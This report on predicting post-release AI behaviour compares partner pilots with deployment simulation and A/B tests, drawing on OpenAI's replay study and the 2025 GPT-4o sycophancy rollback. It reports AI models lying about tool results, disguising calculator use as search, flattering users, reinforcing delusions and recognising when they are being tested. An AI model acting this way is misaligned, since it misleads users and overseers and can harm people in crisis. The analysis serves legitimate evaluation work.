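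A larger pilot could still alert the developer to the problem. With a million conversations and one problem in ten reported, the developer could expect about 20 reports, roughly half of them about distress, so it would almost certainly learn that the problem existed. For many purposes this is more useful than an accurate rate, because a developer can investigate a fault once it knows about it. But a pilot of any size will miss the fault if none of its volunteers use the model in the contexts where it fails.

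### Problems that would show up anywhere

Defenders of pilots have a good reply when a problem occurs at the same rate, r, in every context. The shares p and q each add up to one, so the pilot's rate and the public's rate both equal r, whatever the mix of contexts. In Meng's formula, ρ would be close to zero, and a large pilot would be about as good as a random sample.

Such a problem still has to be common and annoying enough for someone to report it. If it occurred in 1% of conversations and testers reported one occurrence in ten, the developer could expect ten reports from a pilot of 10,000 conversations, and the chance of receiving none would be less than one in 20,000. If it occurred in 0.1%, the developer could expect one report and would have a 37% chance of receiving none.

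The problems that best fit this description are general habits in how a model writes or follows instructions. A model that writes too densely, as pilot users said of Fable 5, or ignores requests for a short answer will probably do so whether the subject is a database or a recipe. DALL·E 3's tendency to draw people as white, young and female also fits, since almost any group of testers will ask for pictures of people.

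Other problems appear only under particular conditions. A model can delete the wrong virtual machines only if it has access to some, and can encourage a delusion only if the user has one. Sycophancy is somewhere in between. A model that flatters programmers about their code may well flatter other people about their plans, so partners could notice it. But they would not learn how often it happens with someone who badly wants reassurance, or how much harm it does.

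There is some evidence that an imperfect sample can be useful. Williams and colleagues replayed past conversations with new models to predict how often the models would misbehave after release. They used both recent ChatGPT conversations and WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them in return for free access. Estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, modestly worse than the 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. But WildChat's volunteers used a general chatbot for whatever they liked, much as the public does, and a pilot made up of law firms and coding companies is further from public use.

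Bradley and colleagues argue that anyone who relies on an unrepresentative survey should give readers a reason to trust it, such as evidence that the outcome is unrelated to what makes the sample unusual. A developer can look for this evidence for a known problem by testing the model in several contexts and comparing how often the problem occurs. It can't do this for a problem nobody has thought of, and a clean pilot doesn't help because it provides no examples to compare.

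## The case for testing on the public's own conversations

A developer with a popular chat app can estimate what the public will ask a new model from the millions of conversations people had with the last one. It can replay those conversations with the new model, a method called deployment simulation. It can also run an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. Both methods test the new model on something close to the public's real mix of contexts, which a partner pilot can't do.

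### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. Suppose it is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2 and removes information that could identify the users. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and discards the rest, including GPT-5.2's reply.
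2. GPT-5.4 writes a new reply to the same message, with the same lead-up in front of it.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI isn't already tracking.
4. Another AI model, the grader, checks each reply for each known problem, using fixed instructions. The share of replies with a problem is OpenAI's forecast of how often it will occur after release.
5. Once GPT-5.4 is out, OpenAI applies the same graders to its real conversations and compares the results with the forecast.

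The grader checks every reply in the sample, including replies to people who would never notice or report a problem, so finding problems depends on the grader's accuracy instead of the reporting rate.

The method also gives a model few clues that it is in a test, which matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into real use and tests, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly 100% of conventional tests.

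### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked eleven kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and nine kinds of misconduct, such as the model claiming to have finished work it hadn't done.

For three of the releases, the researchers looked back at models whose behavior OpenAI already knew. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, was the better test. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for it on March 6, 2026, before its release, and replaced them on April 20 after making the simulation more realistic. The model had been out for weeks by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the results.

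The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a problem really occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 7 or 15. OpenAI warned that the worst errors could be "roughly 10x larger". Six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how uneven the results were:

| Problem (per 100,000 replies) | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate with GPT-5.4 |
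|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools, in which a model invents or misstates what a tool such as web search returned, was very useful. A developer that expected no change from GPT-5.2 would have missed a threefold rise. But the simulation also predicted that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance slightly less often than GPT-5.2, and the real rate went up two and a half times. A good forecast would have been especially valuable here, because a partner pilot would be unlikely to catch the problem either.

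Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two methods that take less work, but not with partner pilots. One method assumed that each problem would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The simulation was more accurate than this in only 11 of the 20 categories, and no more accurate on average. Among the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8, but a developer can't know before release which categories will change that much.

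The other alternative was OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. The simulation was clearly better than these prompts at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Across the releases, both methods made a prediction in 13 cases where a kind of harmful content became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in seven.

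### Calculator hacking

Replaying old conversations with a new model can reveal problems that the old model didn't have. One example is calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting the step as a search. This behavior was new with GPT-5.1, and ChatGPT users encountered it before OpenAI's audit found it. The audit replayed conversations from the GPT-5 period with GPT-5.1, which wrote new replies to the users' old messages.

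OpenAI could therefore have learned about calculator hacking before it released GPT-5.1. This is encouraging, but it is a single example, found in hindsight, of a fairly common problem. Williams and colleagues knew of no other significant new kind of misbehavior in ChatGPT during the period, so nobody yet knows how well the audit finds rarer kinds.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking, and it was too low by a factor of 21. To find out why, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, so any gap had to come from differences between the simulated product and the real one. Those differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI suspects the main cause was a mismatch between the simulation software and the software that runs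 ChatGPT, which it says it has since fixed.

### Public conversations for outside testers

Only the company that runs a chat app can replay its private conversations. Outside researchers, and developers with no users yet, need a substitute. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' chats from 2023 and 2024, could serve as one. They replayed about 100,000 of its conversations using five OpenAI models.

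The WildChat forecasts were less accurate than those from recent ChatGPT conversations, but they were still very informative. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as it had in real use. Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 judge 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of those models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, and the two evaluations ranked them in almost the same order.

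WildChat's conversations are short and dated. About two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the six problems most closely tied to tools and long tasks than for the rest. WildChat is a poor guide to how often a model will lie about its tools, because most of its users weren't using any. It is also unclear how well WildChat would predict the behavior of another company's models, since its volunteers used OpenAI's models and the researchers checked their forecasts only against ChatGPT.

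### What a replay leaves out

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure problems that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for the company as a whole. If each sent one message a week, a one-in-200,000 problem would still occur 6,000 times a week. A bigger sample would catch rarer problems, but OpenAI recommends red-teaming and other targeted tests for the rarest and most serious ones.

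A replay also stops after one reply, so it can't show how the user would respond. If the new model overpraises someone's business idea, that person might return the next day with a grander plan and less patience for doubt, but the replay wouldn't capture that. The assistant's earlier turns also come from the old model, so the replay can't show whether the new model would have steered the conversation somewhere worse before that point.

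Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. But their graders labeled only the last reply in each conversation, so they could miss a gradual change in a user's beliefs over weeks, no matter how many turns the simulation ran.

The sample doesn't fully represent the public either. OpenAI used conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out conversations with attached files and Temporary Chats, which some people may choose because they have something sensitive to discuss. It also left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex. Partners mostly use these products, so a partner pilot can cover part of what this simulation misses.

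A new kind of product has no past conversations to replay. Even in an existing product, people may ask for different things once a model can do more. Williams and colleagues caution that they studied a series of similar models and that their results provide little evidence about a sudden jump in what a model can do.

Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, are the hardest to test this way. A developer can't let an untested model rerun last month's commands on live systems, because it might delete something. OpenAI therefore has a second model imitate the tools' responses. In a test on coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, a judge model tried to tell the real version of each task from the simulated one. At first, it mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. Once the second model had access to the original code, past tool responses and other records,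 the judge made this mistake 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

More capable models may be better at recognizing replayed tasks as tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the internal coding tasks that OpenAI replayed with it. The figure was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original work, which several different models had done. Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model showed such awareness. But if this awareness keeps rising, replays will lose one of their main advantages over conventional tests.

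### A/B tests and the GPT-4o update

An A/B test avoids several of these problems. Real users write their own replies and can use the new model for days. Because users are assigned to a version at random, the two groups should differ in little besides the model. The drawback is that some people get a model that may have an unknown fault, often without knowing they are in a test.

In April 2025, OpenAI relied on such a test and made a serious mistake. It was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company published a longer account a few days later. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, by the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

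The trouble began in training. OpenAI adjusts a model by having it write replies, scoring them on several measures and making high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change looked good separately, but OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that together they weakened the main score that had been limiting sycophancy.

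OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. The winner was known inside the company as HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to the Times.

HH then went to the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team tries out each new version by talking to it, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the Times that HH seemed off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

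Accounts differ on how clearly the staff had identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be partly right, since a tester could describe excessive praise as a matter of tone. In both accounts, staff noticed something wrong and the company launched HH anyway because users liked it.

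The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Complaints started right away. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI also found more serious problems, such as the model validating people's doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day.

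### Why a random sample wasn't enough

Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion, saying it should have paid closer attention to its testers.

The problem was probably what OpenAI measured, not the sample. The people in the A/B test were ordinary ChatGPT users, and they did like HH. But OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the model and came back to it, and people often like flattery. It had also just trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, which were one of the measures in the A/B test. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well in both training and the test. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more certain that users preferred HH.

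The staff who had doubts were a tiny and very unusual group. They knew OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and they judged HH against that standard instead of by whether they enjoyed the conversation. The people who complained after the launch weren't a random sample either; the Times described them as OpenAI's most vocal users. They could compare notes in public and explain what bothered them, whereas an A/B test mostly records clicks.

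This complicates the choice of testers. Representative testers are the right people to show how often something happens if the developer already knows what to count, but unusual testers may be better at noticing things the developer didn't know to look for.

OpenAI had to choose between a vague worry from its staff and a favorable number from its users. With deployment simulation, it could have measured what worried the staff by writing a grader for sycophancy and comparing HH with the old version on the same past conversations. A replay stops after one reply, but one reply to the cafe question was enough to expose the fault. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process at the time, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

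But somebody would still have had to think of testing for sycophancy. The 20 problems in OpenAI's 2026 study include emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions, but not sycophancy as such. OpenAI also uses AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood gets worse, and to assess whether ChatGPT caused the change. This is a sensible way to find unknown problems that upset people, but it is unlikely to catch flattery, because flattery tends to improve the user's mood.

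### What became of the opt-in alpha

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let behavioral problems block a launch even when A/B results looked good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned "in some cases" to add an opt-in alpha phase, in which users could try a model and give direct feedback before launch. The alpha phase was a reasonable response, since volunteers who write comments can describe a fault that thumbs-up ratings don't reveal.

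There is little public evidence that ordinary ChatGPT users ever got such a phase. In September 2025, new versions of ChatGPT's agent appeared in a list of alpha models in the app, but TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT agent upgrades powered by new alpha models* says this was apparently an accident, which OpenAI quickly reversed. The GPT-5.6 models had an alpha in 2026. When the formal preview followed, OpenAI told alpha participants to ask their account representative about their organization's status, which suggests that the alpha was mainly for business customers.

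If so, the 2026 alpha was closer to a partner pilot than to the remedy OpenAI had proposed. The sycophantic update had failed in a consumer app, with people who wanted advice or companionship, and an alpha for organizations would include few of them.

### Learning from broad release

Some problems may be impossible to find without releasing the model. OpenAI argued after the GPT-4o episode that its tests would always miss some things, and that real use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone. It also said that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. A test designed around the previous year's habits would have given those conversations too little weight.

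The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 is another example. OpenAI had made the new model less sycophantic, and some users were upset because they missed GPT-4o. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, the release showed that even people without delusions could form powerful bonds with a model. A partner testing GPT-5 before launch could have judged whether it was better than GPT-4o, but probably couldn't have predicted how people would feel when GPT-4o disappeared.

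The public also found HH's fault within two days of general use, after OpenAI's whole review process had not revealed it. A defender of broad release could say that the company fixed the problem within a week, and that months of private testing might have achieved less.

However, ChatGPT's users had not agreed to this testing, whereas partners sign a contract and know that they have an unfinished model. The users didn't know that the model had changed in any important way, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. Most of them presumably suffered nothing worse than getting flattery instead of honest advice about, say, a business plan, but the same flattery could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

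A developer can learn from the public while exposing far fewer people than a full release would. OpenAI went from a small A/B test to all of ChatGPT in about two days. If it had paused for a week at 5% of its weekly users, about 25 million people would have had the update. That is enough for complaints to reach social media before the other 475 million received it.

A developer also learns from a broad release only what it is prepared to look for. The version that OpenAI restored after the rollback, known as GG, had been in general use since late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions, and didn't release a less flattering default model until August.

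In March, Altman and other leaders received a surge of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. He asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress. The company did not examine a statistical sample of conversations for possible psychosis or mania until after GPT-5 came out. When it did, it found signs in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. OpenAI already had the conversations it needed to run a similar check in March.

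## How partners and the public differ in tasks, settings and languages

The more partners' use differs from the public's, the more a clean pilot can mislead. The invented pilot used made-up shares of coding, everyday help and distress. Replacing them with real shares would require counting one pilot's conversations by task, product and language, then counting the public's the same way. The detailed counts that developers publish cover products already on sale, so this section uses business customers and API developers as stand-ins for partners, and people with individual accounts as stand-ins for the public. Project Glasswing comes closest to an exception because its terms limited use to cybersecurity, which fixed the mix of tasks in advance.

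These stand-ins probably understate the difference, because developers are likely to pick partners from their most active customers, which are even less like the public than the average business is. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks business customers by how many tokens (word fragments) the models produce per active user. In June 2026 the top tenth of firms got 8.3 times as many per user as firms in the middle, up from 2.6 times in January. In a typical week, 21% of active users at the top firms used plugins, which connect a model to a company's data and software, compared with 9% at firms in the middle.

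Even the typical business customer is unusually large. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared American public companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that employers pay for and manage, with those that hadn't. The buyers had a median of 2,934 employees and $2.3 billion in revenue, compared with 424 employees and $210 million for the others.

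### Work and personal use

OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* was an early attempt to count what people with individual accounts ask for. According to Gizmodo, about 47% of their use was for work in June 2024, and 27% a year later. Programming made up 4.2% of messages. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection.

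The drift away from work then continued. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes a steady decline in work messages through December 2025, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says the balance between work and non-work messages followed past trends in the next quarter. The figures come from AI models that sort a sample of 100,000 messages a month. OpenAI's instructions for the sorting give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of a message that is probably work, and "does ice reduce pimples?" as one that probably isn't.

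OpenAI now updates these counts regularly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 and notes that it probably underrepresents business and technical use, because it leaves out company accounts and Codex. That exclusion is useful for a comparison with business customers because it keeps the two groups apart. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something, such as a text or an analysis, when they use it for work. Outside work, they mostly ask for information and advice. Another 7.8% of messages involve making, analyzing or finding images and other media, and the share is more than one in ten in Brazil and Colombia. A partner that reviews contracts would have little reason to try these media tasks.

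Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier to sort 8.7 million messages from 973 organizations, taken six months after each had bought ChatGPT Enterprise. In a given week, more than half of active users did some documentation or technical writing, and nearly half did what the study calls technical digital work. Research, sales, planning, law, data analysis and finance were also common. The tasks vary widely, but most are office work.

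The gap is much wider for agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of users in organizations. Almost all of OpenAI's own active staff used it every week, and it produced more than 99% of the tokens they got from Codex and ChatGPT combined. Among OpenAI's business customers, nearly 75% of messages to agents involve coding or operating computer systems or other agents. Partners and staff are therefore well placed to catch a model that deletes the wrong virtual machine. Developers also rely on their own staff to notice faults, and staff are even less like the public than partners are.

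### Claude's users are different from ChatGPT's

Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, at first had a more technical public than ChatGPT, but its public is becoming more like ChatGPT's. Anthropic (2026) compared a million conversations from one week in February 2026 with a sample from the previous November. Personal use had risen from 35% to 42%, while coursework had fallen from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. Work made up the rest, about 46% in both samples.

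New users account for some of the change. People who had signed up a year earlier used Claude for personal matters in 38% of their conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users. The requests most typical of long-standing users included AI research, managing code versions and startup fundraising. Newer users were more likely to ask for haikus, sports scores and party food ideas. An enthusiast who volunteers to test an unreleased model probably resembles the long-standing users, while most of a growing app's future users will resemble the newer ones. Anthropic cautions that people who signed up early may always have been different, and that early users who disliked Claude have since left.

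Tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs still made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, while OpenAI classed 4.2% of ChatGPT messages as programming. The first category is broader and the two samples are months apart, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain fully. A pilot full of programmers therefore differs less from Claude's public than from ChatGPT's. It will differ more from Claude's public if coding keeps moving from Claude.ai to Anthropic's API, as it did in the months between the two samples.

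Developers using the API also ask for a narrower range of tasks. The ten most common tasks made up 33% of API traffic, compared with 19% of conversations on Claude.ai. The true difference may be larger, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into small requests that the classifier counts as different tasks.

Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users gives a rough idea of who answers when a developer asks for volunteers. Anthropic invited a random sample of users and then dropped those with fewer than five recent sessions, which left about 9,700 people. Roughly 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematical jobs, and only 12% of the 9,700 were women. On ChatGPT, people with typically female names now account for most use. The survey doesn't show how much of the difference comes from who volunteers and how much from who uses Claude, but a developer that recruited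 opt-in testers this way would get few women. It would also miss some of what women do with the model, because women in the survey used Claude Code less than men in similar jobs and worked with Claude more interactively.

### Real shares in the invented pilot

In the invented example, 10% of public conversations involve personal distress. That figure is much too high if the 1.9% of ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection is a fair guide. The table still uses the example's other assumption, that the problem occurs in 1% of conversations about distress and 0.01% of all others.

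| Distress, share of public use | Distress, share of pilot | Problem rate, public | Problem rate, pilot | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.109% | 0.020% | 5.5 |
| 1.9% | 1% | 0.029% | 0.020% | 1.4 |
| 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.029% | 0.011% | 2.6 |

With the more realistic share in the second row, the pilot's overall rate is not far from the public's. But that row assumes that 1% of use in a pilot made up of coding and legal companies would involve distress, which seems high. At 0.1%, in the third row, the pilot would again miss most of the problem.

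The 1.9% is only a rough guide. Someone talking about a relationship may be happy, and someone in distress may ask about sleep, medication or losing a job, which OpenAI's classifier would put under other topics. A small share can also amount to many messages. If each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users sent a single message, 1.9% would be about 23 million messages a week, and a problem in 1% of those would occur about 228,000 times.

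### Weekends and tax day

People's requests also vary by day and hour. In its survey report, Anthropic tracked conversations continuously instead of sampling one week at a time. Personal use in the chat app and Cowork, its agent for general office work, rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Requests for business letters, marketing copy and slides became less common at weekends, while requests for emotional support, medical information and investment advice became more common. People were most likely to ask for help with sleep at around 5 a.m. Personal use of Claude Code and the API rose similarly at weekends, from a lower starting point.

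A partner's staff mostly test a model during working hours, when even the public makes fewer requests of this kind. A pilot of a few days also covers only a small part of the year. On April 14, the day before the American filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The partners who tested Claude Opus 4.6 had it for a few days in winter, and the GPT-5.6 preview ran for 13 days from late June. Testers in either pilot might never have asked about a tax return, so they could have missed a model's tendency to tell people what they wanted to hear about their deductions.

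Deployment simulation has a similar weakness. If a developer replays February's conversations to test a model due for release in March, the sample will contain too few of the tax questions people ask in April and too many about whatever worried people in February. The developer can fix this more easily than in a pilot, by adding conversations from the previous April.

### One model in two products

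A partner and a member of the public can ask for the same thing and get different behavior, because the model is only one part of the product. A company that builds on an API writes its own standing instructions, which the model receives before each conversation. For example, the company might instruct the model to discuss only the contract on the screen and to answer in two paragraphs. The company also decides which tools the model can use and what information it receives about the user. A consumer app has a default personality chosen by the developer, takes questions on almost anything, and may draw on the user's earlier conversations.

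The system prompt alone can greatly change a model's behavior, as it did when Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model did worse without the consumer app's system prompt, so a partner using the API would have seen the weaker behavior unless it had written similar instructions itself. A pilot can therefore also make a model look worse than it will be for the public. A pilot in a narrow product could instead make the model look safer than it will be, since a model told to discuss only contracts has little chance to encourage someone's delusion.

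Anthropic's figures on blog posts show that people work very differently depending on the product. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article in the chat app and Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single user prompt.

People who use a model to write blog posts are likely to encounter different faults depending on how they work. If a user comes back twelve times to defend a weak argument, the model has twelve chances to give in. It has almost no chance to do so when a user sends one prompt and collects the finished post, but it could add a section or invent a quotation that the user might not notice. A developer that sorted its pilot by task would put both uses under "blog posts" and assume the same rate of problems.

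Anthropic also had a classifier rate how much each conversation left to the model's judgment, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code conversations averaged 0.37 points higher than those in chat and Cowork. About a third of that difference came from people producing different kinds of things, and the rest came from people leaving more to the model when producing the same kinds of things. By this measure, weighting the pilot to match the public's tasks would remove about a third of the gap.

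The two groups don't always use the same model either. Opus, Anthropic's more capable and more expensive class of models at the time, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only conversations that used a cheaper model, Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher on autonomy, so model choice isn't the main reason for the difference. It still matters for pilots, because partners mostly want to try a developer's best new model, and their findings may not hold for the smaller one that many of the public will get.

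### Memory and the logged-in user

Researchers usually test a model through an API, which gives it no information about the person asking each question. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, checked whether people logged in to a consumer app get the same answers. They paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Google Gemini users in the United States to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and copy back the replies. They then sent the same prompts to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, many times through the API.

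Nine of the prompts asked for five recommendations, for things like restaurants, films or companies. Logged-in users got more varied answers on all nine. When asked about companies, the models recommended Tesla 93% of the time through the API and 35% of the time to logged-in users. For the clothing company Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%.

The researchers found the same pattern on questions with a correct answer, where variation is more of a problem than in a choice of companies. On one medical question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, the logged-in users between them got all four possible answers, including some that never came up through the API. Wang and colleagues had deliberately picked questions on which the models' answers already varied, so this doesn't mean that ordinary medical answers vary as much.

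The researchers also tried to imitate a logged-in user by putting old WildChat conversations before the question or giving the model a short description of an invented person. They tested GPT-4o mini on 514 MMLU questions. In 23% of cases, adding old conversations produced at least one answer that the model had not given in ten tries without them. The invented profiles did so in 13% of cases. These tests are better evidence that personal history itself changes answers than the comparison with real users, because only the added text differed. In that comparison, ChatGPT's and Gemini's standing instructions could account for some of the difference.

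The study used small models that are now old, and it measured variety and accuracy instead of misbehavior, but it still suggests a gap in API pilots. Unless a partner has built its own memory feature, its staff will see how the model treats a user it knows nothing about. If the model becomes more flattering as it learns about someone, they will see only the start of that. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o changed how the model used memory, among other things, and a partner calling it through an API without that feature could not have tested that change.

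A developer can fill part of this gap without recruiting anyone by adding simulated users to standard tests, as Wang and colleagues recommend. On the recommendation questions, however, the simulated users produced even more variety than real accounts did, so a developer would have to tune them against real users first.

### Languages

Language is probably the easiest difference to overlook, because good performance in English doesn't show how a model behaves in Burmese. By June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users with individual accounts mainly used a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The most common of these languages were Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had grown fastest as a share of users since July 2023. The number of users had grown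 fastest in Africa and Asia.

Claude's use became more concentrated in certain countries between August 2025 and February 2026. The share of the 20 countries with the highest use per person rose from 45% to 48% of the total, adjusted for population. Anthropic notes that technical early adopters still dominate in poorer countries, where few people use Claude. Current users in these countries may therefore resemble partners more than the people who will start using Claude later.

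A partner's home country is a poor guide to the languages in its pilot. Shopify is Canadian and Lovable is Swedish, but in Anthropic's account of Opus 4.6 their staff were testing code and apps. An American company that answers customers' questions worldwide could bring in dozens of languages if it tried the new model on real customers, though its engineers may be reluctant to do that with an unreleased model. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) describes a surge in adoption by organizations outside the United States.

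Even a large pilot can provide little evidence about how a model performs in less-used languages. Suppose that 95% of a pilot's 10,000 conversations are in English and the other 500 are spread evenly over 20 languages, giving each language 25 conversations. If none of those 25 goes wrong, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate in that language at about 12%. If testers report only one problem in ten, a lack of reports sets no upper limit, because the model could fail in all 25 conversations without anyone reporting it.

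Weighting would help with the average. If half of public conversations were in other languages, each such conversation in the pilot would count ten times, and the effective sample size would be about 1,900 by Kish's formula. But the average over 20 languages could look fine despite a serious fault in one of them.

A pilot provides even less evidence about a specific task in languages other than English. If 1% of the invented pilot's 10,000 conversations involve distress, and the rate is the same in every language, only five involve distress in a language other than English. A random 10,000 conversations from the public would contain about 95, using the 1.9% figure and an even split between English and other languages.

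These differences matter because models may behave differently from one language to another. Models learn from far more text in English than in most other languages, and a developer whose staff work in English will find it easiest to write and check examples of good behavior in English. A habit such as refusing dangerous requests could carry over well to Spanish and poorly to Kazakh. Sycophancy is harder to predict, because what counts as flattery in one language may be ordinary politeness in another. A developer has to measure each behavior in each language, since good results for refusals don't show that a model avoids flattery.

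Language also affects whether a developer hears about a problem. An account representative may not be able to read a conversation in Arabic, and a tester who has to explain in English why a reply was condescending in Portuguese may not bother to report it. Reporting rates could therefore be lowest in the languages with the fewest conversations.

Replaying a random sample of the public's recent ChatGPT conversations lets a developer test languages roughly in proportion to their use, without recruiting speakers of each one. The AI grader may still miss faults in a language such as Uzbek, so the developer would need people who read that language to check some of the grader's decisions.

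### Where the groups overlap

Partners and the public overlap. An employee who tests a model at work may ask ChatGPT about a rash that evening. Many business accounts also began with individual ones. Axios describes people who used their own ChatGPT accounts for work and then persuaded their companies to pay for the business version.

Business use is also much less technical than the examples of coding companies suggest. At the average firm in the study by Chatterji and colleagues, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of weekly active users. Executives, founders and partners made up 9%, finance and marketing staff about 5% each, and sales staff about 4%. Many others had jobs outside these groups or titles that the researchers couldn't classify. Early-career workers sent the most messages, eight or nine more a week than the average user at the same firm.

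Agents are spreading beyond programmers as well. Between February and the summer of 2026, the number of weekly Codex users at OpenAI's business customers grew 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, compared with fivefold in engineering. These multiples partly reflect tiny starting points, and OpenAI doesn't give the user counts. But a pilot of a new agent in 2026 could include lawyers and recruiters who would not have used one a year earlier.

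People also use AI for work outside their own profession. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) found that 43.5% of the work messages they could tie to a particular occupation concerned tasks from an occupation other than the user's. These messages made up 16.8% of all work messages, since many tasks, such as writing an email, belong to no particular occupation. A marketing manager who asks for help with a database is a beginner at that task, much like a member of the public. This weakens the idea that partners are experts in everything they test, and makes their pilots somewhat more representative.

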